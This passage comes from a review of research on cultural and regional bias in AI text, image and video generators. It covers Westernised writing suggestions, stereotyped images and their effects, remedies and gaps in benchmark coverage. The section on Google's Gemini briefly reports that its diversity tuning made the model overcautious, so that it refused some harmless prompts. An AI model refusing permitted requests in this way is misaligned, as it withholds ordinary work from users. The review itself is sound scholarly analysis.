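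The researchers also trained a classifier to guess a writer's country. It was right for 90.6% of texts written without AI and 83.5% of texts written with it. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. People are unlikely to mention a national dish in an email about leave, so the fall suggests that the AI changed their phrasing as well as their subject matter. However, only 65 emails were written with AI.

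Some of the content also changed. An Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one who used AI wrote about family gatherings and exchanging gifts. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. No Indian chose sushi without AI, but it appeared in three of the texts written with AI. The first festival suggested was always Christmas, but this had little effect, as 3 of 24 Indians wrote about Christmas without AI and 5 of 36 did with AI.

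The Indian participants were online workers, and 85% had a degree, so they may have been more familiar with American writing than most Indians. The experiment also didn't test whether people kept writing in the new style after the suggestions stopped.

### Reactions to pictures and text about one's own group

*I don't see myself represented here at all* (Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan, 2024) reports interviews with 14 Stable Diffusion users from 12 countries. Each person looked at 50 pictures for each of two prompts that matched their nationality, their gender or both. A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody like himself in either set and called this "pretty sad". A woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh was disappointed for the same reason. An Indian man from a city thought it made sense to show mostly rural people, but had expected one or two pictures of people like him.

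A Venezuelan woman reacted most strongly. Eight of the 50 pictures of women from her country were black squares, which Stable Diffusion displays when its filter classifies a picture as too sexual to show. She was "too mad to talk" for the first few minutes of the task. The researchers had told participants what the squares meant and that few prompts produced them, which probably made her angrier.

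These interviews are good evidence that such pictures upset some of the people they portray, but they can't show how common the reaction is or how long it lasts. The study also had 133 online participants, but they ranked pictures of "a person", so their answers don't show how people react to pictures of their own country.

In interviews and focus groups in Bangladesh, artists said that image generators misinterpreted nuances of language and couldn't produce local forms of art, which limited what they could make. These accounts are better evidence of extra effort than the writing experiment, although they are self-reported.

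Dhiraj Singha, a Dalit academic, told MIT Technology Review that an experience with ChatGPT had brought back the pain of being considered unworthy of an academic job. The magazine's 2025 investigation found caste bias in GPT-5 and in OpenAI's video generator, Sora. According to *why ai caste bias is more dangerous than you think*, a blog post about the investigation, three of Sora's first ten images for "a Dalit behaviour" showed animals. Ten images are too few to estimate a rate, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation.

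The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes a larger test that used thousands of prompts. ChatGPT-5 often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit", and when asked who was clever, it overwhelmingly chose Brahmins, traditionally the highest caste. Neither these tests nor Singha's account shows that Dalit applicants lost jobs or university places because of a model's answers.

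### AI images in aid and health campaigns

Down reported in the *Guardian* article *AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images being used by aid agencies* (2025) that AI images of extreme poverty were appearing in large numbers on stock-photo sites and that leading health charities increasingly used them. Critics use the term "poverty porn" for pictures that exploit suffering to attract attention or donations. Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues call the AI version "poverty porn 2.0" in *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era* (2025).

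Alenichev, who had earlier published close readings of such AI-generated images, collected examples from charity campaigns. Futurism's *Charities Using AI-Generated Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money* reports over 100 examples, while PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025) mentions hundreds. They include images from the United Nations and from a campaign against child marriage by the children's charity Plan International. The collection shows that charities use such images, but not how often, because Alenichev was looking for them.

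Charities have reasons besides cost for using AI images. *The elephant in the room*, an article on AI images in global health, notes that a generated picture can protect the anonymity of vulnerable people. Similarly, Amnesty International said it used AI pictures of police violence in Colombia to avoid exposing real protesters. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, Amnesty had labelled the pictures as AI but quickly withdrew them after critics said they damaged its credibility.

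Labelling pictures of poverty as AI-generated doesn't answer the objection that they are stereotyped. Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, points out that the pictures on sale are clearly marked as AI, and finds it more alarming that people buy them anyway. A charity that asks for a picture of a starving child can't blame the stereotype on the model's defaults. *The elephant in the room* argues that the generators learned from a long history of biased photographs of Africa. The main change may therefore be that such pictures are now cheaper and no longer require a real child or anyone's consent.

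Evidence on how the public reacts is limited. According to the University of East Anglia, *Artificial Authenticity* analysed 171 AI images and over 400 public comments on campaigns by 17 organisations, and found that commenters discussed the use of AI instead of the cause. People who comment may not be typical of those who see a campaign, and their comments don't show whether donations fell.

Van Kolfschooten and Pilottin (2024), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images*, report that AI-generated health images increasingly appear in newspapers, advertisements, teaching materials and academic journals. They warn that this may reinforce stereotypes about patients, but they did not measure the effect on audiences.

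### Whether stereotyped images change beliefs

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports the most relevant experiments on beliefs. In one, Americans looked at six AI-generated pictures of Middle Eastern men and described each man's age, skin tone and facial hair. Some participants saw six bearded men, while others saw more varied faces. Everyone then estimated the percentage of Middle Eastern men who have beards.

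Participants who had seen pictures of six bearded men gave higher estimates than a separate group who had seen no pictures, and those who had seen varied faces gave lower ones. A similar experiment on women's head coverings had the same result. Whether the researchers attributed the pictures to AI or to an artist made no significant difference.

The researchers registered their plans in advance and assigned the pictures at random, so the pictures very probably caused the difference. But the estimates came immediately after a task that drew attention to beards or head coverings, and the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasted. An estimate about beards also doesn't necessarily reflect hostility. AlDahoul and colleagues treat lower estimates as less biased, but lower estimates may not be more accurate.

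Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, tested automatic associations instead of estimates. Across three experiments, 1,881 Americans looked at AI-generated pictures of people in jobs such as nurse and physicist, then took a test of how quickly they sorted words when "men" and "brilliance" shared a key. Higher scores in the table mean a stronger association between men and brilliance.

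| Pictures shown | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.18 | |
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| All people match the stereotype | 0.18 | | |
| Three in four match it | 0.15 | | |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 0.22 | | 0.17 |
| All people contradict the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures didn't strengthen the association. The first experiment was large enough to rule out an increase of more than roughly 0.16 standard deviations, which is small. Sim and colleagues suggest that a brief exposure may not change a bias that is already strong. Pictures that contradicted the stereotype weakened the association in the first experiment. In the second, the association was significantly weaker only in comparison with people who had seen no pictures, and in the third it was not reduced.

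These results don't necessarily conflict with those of AlDahoul and colleagues, who also found that pictures of only men raised estimates of how many men work in certain professions. A few pictures may be enough to change such an estimate but not an association built up over a lifetime.

Stereotyped images can also affect which content people choose. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five preregistered experiments with 2,994 Americans. People made fewer biased choices when they had fewer stereotyped images to choose from. Making them aware of the problem didn't stop them from picking stereotypes that seemed harmless. In interviews for *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images* (2025), participants often preferred a relatable or attractive image to a more accurate one.

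### Whether images change how people treat others

Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested whether AI faces affect judgements of real people. They had 570 Americans assess job candidates. Eight of the candidates had ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or very attractive AI faces, depending on the condition. Everyone also assessed the same twelve candidates with photographs of real faces. Participants who saw the AI faces chose to interview 72.5% of these twelve, compared with 77.4% among those who saw ordinary photographs. They also rated the twelve as less trustworthy and less suitable for the job. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

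The hiring experiment was well designed to show that AI faces can affect how people judge others, although it was a simulation and the researchers deliberately chose unusually attractive faces. It did not test for cultural bias. In a separate audit of 27 image generators, Alvero and colleagues found that faces from prompts naming Nigerians scored lowest on automated measures of attractiveness, but the hiring experiment did not test whether this puts real Nigerian candidates at a disadvantage.

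### Tourism, public opinion and future training data

The Ugandan evaluator in the study by Kiden and colleagues feared that Gemini's pictures would put tourists off. The experiment on beards lends some support to this fear, since pictures of thatched huts could also change what people believe about Kampala. But people planning a trip also see photographs, prices and reviews, which may matter more. Researchers could test the fear directly by randomly assigning people to see either AI pictures or photographs of the city, then asking them some weeks later where they would like to go.

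To change public opinion, the effect of AI images would also have to last. Neuroscience News describes an experiment in which people who had looked at gender-biased online images showed more bias three days later than people who had read gender-biased text. This makes a lasting effect of AI images more plausible, but the experiment concerned gender, and its images weren't made by AI. The attitude experiments with AI images all used American participants and mostly tested gender or race, so they give little evidence about how stereotyped images affect opinions of particular countries.

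Agarwal and colleagues also worry about a feedback loop, in which people publish Westernised text, developers train new models on it, and those models make even more Western suggestions. Their experiment supports only the first step, that people's writing becomes more Western. Some training on generated images already happens, since the *Lens* team included synthetic images in its training data. That doesn't show that the bias grows from one model to the next, because developers can filter their data. AI labels on stock-photo sites, for example, would make it easier to leave out generated pictures of poverty.

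## Attempts to reduce the bias, and how well they work

Researchers and developers have tried to reduce bias by changing the prompt, the model, its training data, or the scores that guide training. Most of these methods improved results in their own tests, but the tests were small and few involved systems that the public uses.

### Asking for a wider range of people

The simplest remedy is a general rule that pictures should show a range of people. Google applied one in February 2024, when it added image generation to its Gemini app. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the app so that a user who asked for football players, or someone walking a dog, wouldn't get people of only one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for prompts that clearly shouldn't show a range. MobileSyrup (2024)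 reported that the app had produced images of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers and non-white Founding Fathers of the United States. According to Raghavan, the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people about three weeks after the launch. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* dates the pause to a Thursday, the day before Raghavan's post. Raghavan mentions only "tuning", which could mean instructions added to prompts, further training, or both.

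The episode shows that a rule for varying people's ethnicity needs exceptions for historical subjects and for prompts that specify who should appear. It isn't evidence against variety for prompts like "a football player", where no ethnicity is the correct one. Google didn't publish how often the rule helped or failed, so nobody outside the company knows. Varying people's ethnicity also does little to reduce regional bias in settings and objects, as DALL·E 2's images of North American household objects showed.

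Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much asking for diversity reduces historical accuracy in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They listed 600 groups of people from historical events and used Wikipedia to find out which races each group included. They asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 to draw the groups, with and without a request for racial diversity. Software sorted the faces into seven racial categories, and the team checked whether each category was correctly present or absent. For example, if a group was entirely white and the picture showed white and Black people, six of the seven categories were correct.

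DALL·E 3 got 64.9% of the categories right without the diversity request and 56.6% with one version of it. Errors rose from about 2.5 per picture to 3, so most of them occurred without the request too, though the face-sorting software may have caused some. When a language model first looked up the group on Wikipedia and added the facts to the prompt, accuracy rose to 68.6%, even with the diversity request. The team couldn't test Gemini because Google had switched off its ability to generate pictures of people.

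Participants in Kiden and colleagues' workshops suggested two other ways to handle vague prompts. A model asked for "a doctor" could offer pictures from several cultural settings and let the user choose, or it could take the user's location into account. Neither approach would have produced the historically inaccurate images of German soldiers.

### Looking up the object first

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Culture-TRIP*, also look up facts before drawing, but for objects that the image model hardly knows. Their method has four steps:

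1. Software searches Wikipedia for the object, then the web if Wikipedia has too little.
2. A language model, Llama 3 70B, works the useful facts into the prompt.
3. The same model gives the new prompt up to 10 points each for clarity, background, purpose, visual detail and comparison with a better-known object.
4. If the total is above 40, the process stops. Otherwise the model writes feedback and goes back to step 2, for up to five rounds.

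One example starts with the prompt "The task was made easier with a degchi." A degchi is a cooking pot that the test lists as Pakistani. Wikipedia had no suitable entry, and the web search returned what look like shop descriptions of brass pots for Indian kitchens. The final prompt describes a deep vessel of heavy brass with room for milk, tea or vegetable curry, which an image model can draw without knowing the word "degchi". But it also mentions the pot's "rich flavors and aromas", which an image can't show, and calls the pot Indian. Pakistani participants in the 2023 focus groups had complained about this practice of using India to represent all of South Asia. None of the five criteria directly measures factual accuracy.

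The published scores for another object, the hangari (a Korean earthenware jar for fermenting food), show how a round of feedback works. An early prompt scored 34, with only 4 points for comparison. The feedback was to add a similar vessel from another culture, and the next version mentioned Japanese donabe pots, a rounded body and a narrow neck. It scored 44, so the process stopped.

To test the method, 66 people from eight countries ranked pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 2 from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). For cultural representation, the average rank improved from 2.73 with the plain prompt to 2.18 with the full method. Adding unedited facts gave 2.53, and refining the prompt only for background and purpose gave 2.56, so most of the improvement came from the visual description. The full method beat the plain prompt in 61% of direct comparisons, a moderate gain over the 50% that would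 mean no improvement. The gain was larger for objects that seldom appear in the captions of Re-LAION, so a newer model that can already depict more objects may benefit less.

Culture-TRIP revises prompts, and prompt revision is the step that added snow and chalets in the experiments by Urman and colleagues. Revision is probably safer when it describes an object the user named than when it adds scenery, but Jeong and colleagues didn't count clichés. In commercial systems, the built-in reviser might also rewrite the improved prompt, and Urman and colleagues point out that users typically can't see that step or switch it off.

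*Ara-Pic* (Elsharif, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop for Arabic culture. A multimodal model rewrites the prompt to raise the picture's score on a Cultural Relevance Index, which adds points for cultural elements and subtracts penalties. The team evaluated the method with the same index, so a higher score shows that the loop can raise that score, but not that Arab viewers would prefer the pictures. If the index gives more credit for more visible signs of culture, it could even reward exoticism.

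### Separate agents for video

*When Cultures Move* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes MAVEN, a method in which three copies of a language model each rewrite one part of a video prompt. For "an American person eating dumplings at Bran Castle", one copy acts as an American and describes the person, another acts as a Chinese observer and describes the eating, and the third acts as a Romanian tour guide and describes the castle. A fourth copy merges the results.

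One study tested prompt rewriting on an open video model, CogVideoX-5B, using 243 prompts about Chinese, American and Romanian culture. Splitting the rewriting into parts raised a CLIP-based score for cultural relevance by 4.6%, and the average rating from Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from about 2.6 to 3.6 out of 5. But prompts rewritten entirely by a single language model scored about 3.4, so splitting the work added little. Some of the gain may also come from the prompts being longer, since the study didn't compare them with equally long prompts that left out culture.

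No people rated the videos. Gemini rated them from a single frame each, which is a poor way to judge a dance. The largest gain, from 2.86 to 4.43, was for locations, all of which were landmarks. The choice of categories is also debatable, because a Chinese person playing the guzheng, a Chinese zither, at the Potala Palace in Tibet counts as a scene from a single culture.

### Changing the model itself

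An image model may be able to draw Turkish buildings and still produce a generic one when someone asks in Turkish for "a traditional building". In *Where Culture Fades*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) searched two multilingual image models for the units, called neurons, that respond to cultural words, and found a few in a single layer of the text encoder. Other AI models could identify the culture in 35.62% of PEA-Diffusion's pictures. That share fell to 7.65% with these neurons switched off, but only to 33.04% with random neurons switched off.

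The researchers then tried two remedies: making these neurons respond more strongly, and training a small addition to that one layer. The table shows how often the AI judges picked the correct language or region out of 15.

| Method | AltDiffusion | PEA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 23.05% | 21.65% |
| Culture described in the prompt | 44.39% | 35.62% |
| Neurons amplified | 30.06% | 33.91% |
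| One layer trained | 32.66% | 36.63% |

Both remedies worked, but describing the culture in the prompt did about as well for one model and much better for the other, so the remedies are mainly useful when users don't think to do that. The measure assumes that a picture should reveal its culture. For example, one test prompt asked for a silver milk jug, and a jug that could come from any country would count as a failure. Fifty experts in cultural studies also preferred the adjusted pictures, which is better evidence than the AI judges' scores.

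### Training on pictures from communities

In *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) changed the model's training data. For each of China, South Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria, they recruited at least five people who had lived there. Each person supplied 20 to 30 captioned pictures of traditional and modern life, for a total of 150 to 200 pictures per country.

With so few pictures, a model can easily memorise them. The researchers therefore penalised it for tying a detailed caption too closely to one photograph. They also used the original model's mistakes as examples of what to avoid. For each contributed photograph, they had the original Stable Diffusion draw a picture with the same layout, then trained the new version to move towards the photograph and away from the old picture:

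loss = max(d(new, photograph) − λ d(new, old) + m, 0)

Here d is the difference between two pictures, as measured by a model trained to compare them, λ sets how much the old picture matters, and m is a margin. If λ is 1 and m is 0.2, a new picture that is 0.5 from the photograph and 0.4 from the old picture has a loss of 0.3, and training continues. The loss reaches zero once the new picture is at least 0.2 closer to the photograph than to the old picture.

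Fifty-one people with at least five years' experience of one of the countries ranked the results. From the original model to the full method, the average rank improved from 3.07 to 1.84 for cultural representation and from 2.98 to 1.91 for avoiding stereotypes. Training on the same pictures with the memorisation penalty but without the contrast reached 2.56 for representation. CLIPScore fell slightly, from 0.813 to 0.799, so a developer who relied on it would have rejected the version that people preferred. The new pictures also tended to look more modern, which is useful because many other systems add traditional dress.

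This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, although it covers only five countries and an early image model. The rankings also only compare the pictures with each other, so the best of four may still be wrong. Sahu and colleagues had more mixed results when they added cultural tags to training data for language models.

### Correcting the score

A reward model grades pictures while an image generator is being tuned, and if it scores Western-looking pictures higher, tuning can make the generator more Western. In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, Chang and Chen (2026) tried to prevent this with a small reward model trained on pairs of pictures from CulturalFrames. They gave it a fixed instruction to consider family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and festivals, and added a component that lets it look back at fine visual details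 before scoring.

The training turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

For a prompt about children playing Japanese taiko drums, the model scored the picture people preferred at 1.14 and the other at 0.44, which implies a 67% chance that people would prefer the first. People objected to the second picture partly because the sticks missed the drums, a fault that can be spotted without any knowledge of Japan.

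The new model agreed with people on 83.49% of pairs, compared with 76.83% for the best existing scorer tested, 72.54% for GPT-4o and 52.60% for CLIPScore. The comparison favours the new model, because only it had trained on this kind of data, and Chang and Chen had removed pairs with close human scores. Its rank correlation with human scores was barely higher than the best existing scorer's (0.375 against 0.363). Chang and Chen give one result for all ten countries together, and that result doesn't show whether a preference for Western pictures has shrunk. Most importantly, they haven't used the model to train an image generator.

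A scorer can also be used as a filter, without retraining the image generator. The scorers in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* had some success as filters on pictures from fairly recent models, including GPT-Image-1 and Imagen 4 Ultra. Each scorer needed about 300 ratings before its results levelled off, which is a lot of work for one volunteer but far less than collecting a training set. But a filter can only choose among the pictures it receives, and even a perfect one would have rejected every picture Johnson and colleagues generated of Kerala's racing boats, because none met the community's criteria.

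### How far the tests reach

The table compares the main tests.

| Remedy | Cultures covered | Image or video model | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture-TRIP | 8 countries | Stable Diffusion 2 | 66 people |
| MAVEN | 3 countries | CogVideoX-5B | CLIP and Gemini |
| Amplified neurons | 15 languages or regions | AltDiffusion, PEA-Diffusion | AI models and 50 experts |
| SCoFT | 5 countries | Stable Diffusion | 51 people |
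| Chang and Chen's reward model | 10 countries | None retrained | Existing human ratings |

Even the human ratings may not represent the cultures shown. Culture-TRIP accepted raters with three years' experience of a country and had five to twelve per country, most aged 30 or under. A newcomer may prefer the picture with the most recognisable local details, which someone who grew up there may find touristy.

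None of the five remedies in the table was tested inside a current commercial product, where built-in revision and safety rules could change the result. The studies also did not combine remedies, for example by using a cultural reward model to tune a generator already trained on community photographs.

### Control over community data

Some remedies depend on people supplying local knowledge. Participants in workshops held by Kiden and colleagues feared that developers would exploit communities by taking their material, so they wanted communities to keep control of it. They also wanted communities to develop their own technology, and suggested that companies hire cultural experts instead of only consulting them.

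Consent can be difficult even in a small project like *SCoFT*. Contributors could supply links from Google searches as well as their own photographs, so the photographers and the people pictured may not have agreed. The community scorers offer more control, because disability organisations choose and describe the photographs themselves, and the researchers obtained written consent.

Some communities may not want their information used in training, and one workshop participant suggested that a model should refuse to draw a community that has made this choice. But the participant from Myanmar wanted a recognisable Rohingya face and couldn't get one, and a refusal would have been another form of erasure. Developers would have to ask each community which it prefers, and decide who can answer for it.

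## Which regions, languages and groups the research covers

Researchers can only find bias against the places and groups they test for. The studies described so far often cover the same countries and hardly touch others. The most detailed evidence on these gaps concerns text, but image and video studies have similar gaps in the countries they cover.

### Comparing web text with benchmarks

In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) checked whether benchmarks cover the cultural subjects that people in each region write about online. They used FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of web text for training language models, which together hold 30.9 billion documents sorted by language but not by place.

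The team assigned regions from web addresses alone. A page could count as British if its address ended in ".uk", contained a folder such as "/uk/", or belonged to a site the team had already linked to Britain using other web records. This method is fast enough for billions of pages, but only 25.6% of them received a region, since an ending such as ".com" doesn't indicate one. The label also doesn't show where the writer lives. Even among the labels the team trusted most, only 41.4% matched the place declared in the page's own code.

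The team took up to 10,000 documents from each of 5,954 locales, which are pairs of a language and a region, such as Arabic in Egypt. Software grouped the documents into topics, such as restaurants or US politics, and matched each topic to one of 14 categories of culture, including knowledge, artefacts, dialects, and norms and morals. A language model checked nearly every match. For comparison, two of the researchers sorted 277 cultural benchmarks into the same categories by hand.

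Combining the 14 categories with 19 parts of the world gives 266 cells, such as "dialects in Central Asia". All 266 had at least 50 web documents, the threshold for having enough text, but 56 (21%) had no benchmark. The Caribbean lacked benchmarks in 11 of the 14 categories, Central America in 10, Central Asia in 7 and Middle Africa (the UN's name for the area around Cameroon and the Congo) in 6.

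Both thresholds are low. Fifty documents are very few in a collection of billions, and a single benchmark about one country is enough for a cell to count as covered for its whole region. Many of the other 210 cells may therefore include countries that no benchmark covers.

### Why the double blind spots disappeared

An earlier version of the analysis found "double blind spots", cells with neither web text nor a benchmark, including every category for the Caribbean. Al Ghussin and colleagues attribute them to sampling, because that version used all the documents in other languages but only about one in fifty of the English ones. The table shows the results with all the English documents included.

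| Region | English documents, sample | English documents, full data | Documents in the region's other main languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean | 1.4 million | 66.5 million | 3.6 million |
| Middle Africa | 449,000 | 20.5 million | 1.6 million |
| Central America | 372,000 | 18.8 million | 33.9 million |
| Central Asia | 85,000 | 4.7 million | 15.7 million |

The explanation seems incomplete, because even the sample had 1.4 million English documents from the Caribbean, while 14 categories with 50 documents each would need only 700. The earlier version may also have counted differently.

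The extra text is also more informative for some regions than others. English is an official language in much of the Caribbean, so English pages from there could well be local. In Middle Africa, French is more common as an official language, yet English pages outnumber those in the region's other main languages by about 13 to 1. Some of these pages may have little to do with the region, because people outside a country also use its web domain.

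### Individual locales

Gaps in the web text appear in single locales as well as whole regions. Of all combinations of locale and category, 26.5% had both text and a benchmark, 63.9% had only text, 1.9% had only a benchmark and 7.7% had neither. Chichewa in Malawi, with 546 documents, had neither in any category. Bosnian in Bosnia had 3 million documents but no benchmark tied to the country. A missing benchmark doesn't always mean that researchers have neglected a place. British English, the largest locale with 1.33 billion documents, had no benchmark in 8 of the 14 categories.

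The automatic topic labels are unreliable. Two people independently sorted 100 topics into the categories, and their agreement was only 0.25 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled on a shared answer for 85 topics, and the final automatic labels matched just 22.4% of those, a kappa of 0.15. Guesses spread evenly over the 14 categories would match about 7%.

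To test the effect of labelling errors, the team randomly reassigned topics 1,000 times at the error rate they had observed. All 266 regional cells still had enough text every time. Labelling errors in the web text are therefore fairly unlikely to affect the figure of 56 cells without a benchmark, but the figure also depends on how two researchers sorted the benchmarks by hand. Before the researchers discussed their differences, they agreed on an average of only 43% of the categories that either had assigned to a benchmark.

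The percentages for locales are much less reliable. The main method spreads each topic over several categories, and when the team put each topic into a single category instead, the share of combinations with neither text nor a benchmark rose from 7.7% to 37.6%. In addition, more than half of the documents came from one website in 34% of locales, so the topics found for those locales may largely reflect that one site.

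### What a language label hides

Al Ghussin and colleagues also compared places that share a language, using the Jensen–Shannon distance between their mixes of categories. If p and q are a category's shares in two places, and m is the average of p and q, the distance is:

distance = √(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m))

The distance is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes that share no categories. For example, if one place splits its text 50–50 between two categories and another splits it 60–40, the distance between them is 0.085.

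Arabic documents from Egypt and Morocco were 0.079 apart, English documents from India and the United States 0.071, and Chinese documents from mainland China and Taiwan 0.047. These differences are modest but much larger than those between random halves of one locale's documents, which were rarely more than 0.002 apart. They may partly reflect which websites dominate each sample. An Arabic benchmark that draws on Egyptian sources may not represent Morocco.

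### Countries in image and video studies

No comparable audit covers the image studies described earlier, but their country lists allow a rough count. The table covers the African and Asian countries in five studies: the image ratings by Kiden and colleagues, the prompt-revision study by Urman and colleagues, *GeoDiv* by Basu and colleagues, *CuRe* by Rege and colleagues, and *CultureVidBench* by Han and colleagues. A country counts once for each study that tested it, however few prompts the study used. The regions follow the United Nations' groupings, which place Iran in South Asia.

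| Region | In two or more studies (number) | In one study |
|---|---|---|
| East Asia | China (4), Japan (3), South Korea (3) | Taiwan |
| South Asia | India (4), Pakistan (2) | Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Iran |
| Southeast Asia | Indonesia (2), Malaysia (2), Philippines (2) | Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam |
| West Asia | Lebanon (2) | Israel, Palestine, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, United Arab Emirates |
| Central Asia | | Kazakhstan |
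| North Africa | Egypt (3), Morocco (2) | Algeria, Tunisia |
| West Africa | Nigeria (4) | Ghana |
| East Africa | Ethiopia (2) | Uganda, Zimbabwe |
| Middle Africa | | Cameroon |
| Southern Africa | | South Africa |

This tally covers only five named studies. Other image benchmarks would add a few countries, including Kenya, which Seo and colleagues tested, and Azerbaijan, which is in CULTDIFF. But they would also raise the counts for countries that already lead, since CUBE covers Nigeria, India and Japan, and CULTDIFF covers China and South Korea.

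Central Asia and Middle Africa are two of the regions with the most missing text benchmarks, and the evidence on each comes from one country in one study. For Kazakhstan, about three evaluators judged 39 pictures from Gemini, and the evidence on Cameroon comes from prompts in French. Claims about how image generators portray "Africa" are often largely about Nigeria, the only country south of the Sahara in *GeoDiv*.

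Twelve of the table's 33 countries, including Ghana, Bangladesh and South Africa, appear only in *CuRe*. But its way of choosing items favours places that people have already photographed. Rege and colleagues took items from Wikimedia, the family of sites that includes Wikipedia, and dropped a country from a category if it had fewer than four pictures there. The study therefore can't show whether models draw a country's flatbreads badly if too few pictures of them have been uploaded.

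The studies by Kiden et al., Urman et al. and Basu et al. all include Mexico. The only other Latin American country in any of the three is Colombia, in *GeoDiv*. None of them includes a Caribbean country or a Pacific island state, and their only country in Oceania is Australia, in the prompt-revision study.

Some studies cover Europe far better. In the prompt-revision study, 13 of the 25 places and 17 of the 31 pairings of language and place are European. Eleven of its 15 languages are European, and the others are Arabic, Hindi, and simplified and traditional Chinese, counted separately. Urman and colleagues wanted at least one place in each major subregion, but needing native speakers to check every translation limited their choice.

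One study included French for Morocco and Cameroon, and Russian for Ukraine, partly to examine how colonial languages affect a model's output, but left that analysis for later work. Comparing French with a Cameroonian language would be a natural next step, since the study's design can't show whether a prompt in Ewondo, for instance, would produce different clichés.

### When a count of countries misleads

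A test can also cover many countries but include few questions about each one. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) examined SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI uses to test language models. Developers use the scores as evidence of what a model knows, although SimpleQA isn't a cultural benchmark. At first, 362 of the questions (8.4%) appear to concern the Global South.

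Of those 362 questions, 128 are about Colombia, and 117 of these are about when a Colombian municipality, such as Sonsón in Antioquia, was founded. Zahra and colleagues trace the 117 questions to a single contributor, a pattern that the SimpleQA Verified paper, which presents a corrected version of the benchmark, had also reported. They make up 2.7% of the whole benchmark, so a model could gain nearly three percentage points by memorising founding dates, even if it could not answer any questions about Colombian food, music or manners. Without the questions about Colombia, the Global South's share of the benchmark falls to 5.4%.

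The same questions also leave out much of Colombia's own history. In them, a place begins on an official date, often from Spanish colonial administration, even though people may already have lived there for centuries. An Indigenous account of the same place might be just as important to residents, but it wouldn't fit a test that requires one indisputable answer from a written source. Adding questions about more countries doesn't help if they all take the same form.

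The count of Colombian questions is easy to check, but the paper's broader scores are less reliable. Zahra and colleagues rated questions on six kinds of cultural narrowness, mostly with automatic rules. Two people also rated 52 questions by hand. Even after they discussed their disagreements, they agreed less often than chance would predict (a negative alpha) on two of the six kinds, including whether a question ignores the Global South or views it through a colonial lens. The researchers also wrote 50 alternative questions, on topics such as oral traditions and community knowledge, which scored much better. The ratings can therefore separate the two sets, but the researchers designed both the rating system and the alternatives.

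Chatbot Arena tests models by having users vote for the better of two answers. In a sample of 600 of its conversations, 76.3% of the prompts were in English, although English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once. Language is only a rough guide to where users live, since many Indians write to chatbots in English, but the votes can hardly reflect how well a model answers in Hindi.

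### Groups within countries

Nearly all of these studies use the country as their smallest unit, so they can't detect bias against a group within a country. Han and colleagues acknowledge that *CultureVidBench* may miss minority and regional practices for this reason. The Rohingya are an extreme case, because Myanmar isn't in the table above, and even a benchmark that included it would probably miss them unless its prompts named them. The evidence that image generators fail to produce recognisable Rohingya faces comes from one workshop participant.

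Most evidence about minorities comes from small community studies and investigations, such as focus groups in which a Dalit academic criticised pictures of Dalit life, or an interview with a woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh. These accounts are convincing evidence of particular failures, but they can't show whether models treat Dalits worse than other Indians across thousands of ordinary prompts. Tests of caste bias in ChatGPT suggest that models do treat Dalits worse in some kinds of text.

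Researchers have done even less to compare urban and rural life. *GeoDiv* uses prompts like "a house in Nigeria" that don't specify Lagos or a village, so its scores for wealth and upkeep can't show whether cities or villages are missing from the images. Kiden and colleagues named Kampala in some prompts, and Gemini still drew thatched huts. Repeating that test for several cities and villages per country would take little work and would distinguish a model that associates Uganda with villages from one that can't draw a Ugandan city.

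Diasporas are harder to fit into this research because most prompts treat culture and country as the same thing. A test that compares "a wedding in Nigeria" with "a wedding in the UK" has no clear category for a Nigerian wedding in London. Urman and colleagues use 20 prompts about immigration for each place, but the words added to them name the country where the scene happens, not where the people came from.

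The choice of raters can also leave out diasporas. Han and colleagues screened raters by nationality, current residence and first language, so their raters are more likely to know daily life in the country. Rege and colleagues required only a matching nationality. Their raters identified more with their country of nationality than with their country of residence, especially those from Africa, Asia and South America. The researchers take this as a sign that many were immigrants. Emigrants may have a picture of home that is years out of date, but people who have never left may not notice how their country looks to outsiders.

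### Food and dress, values and conduct

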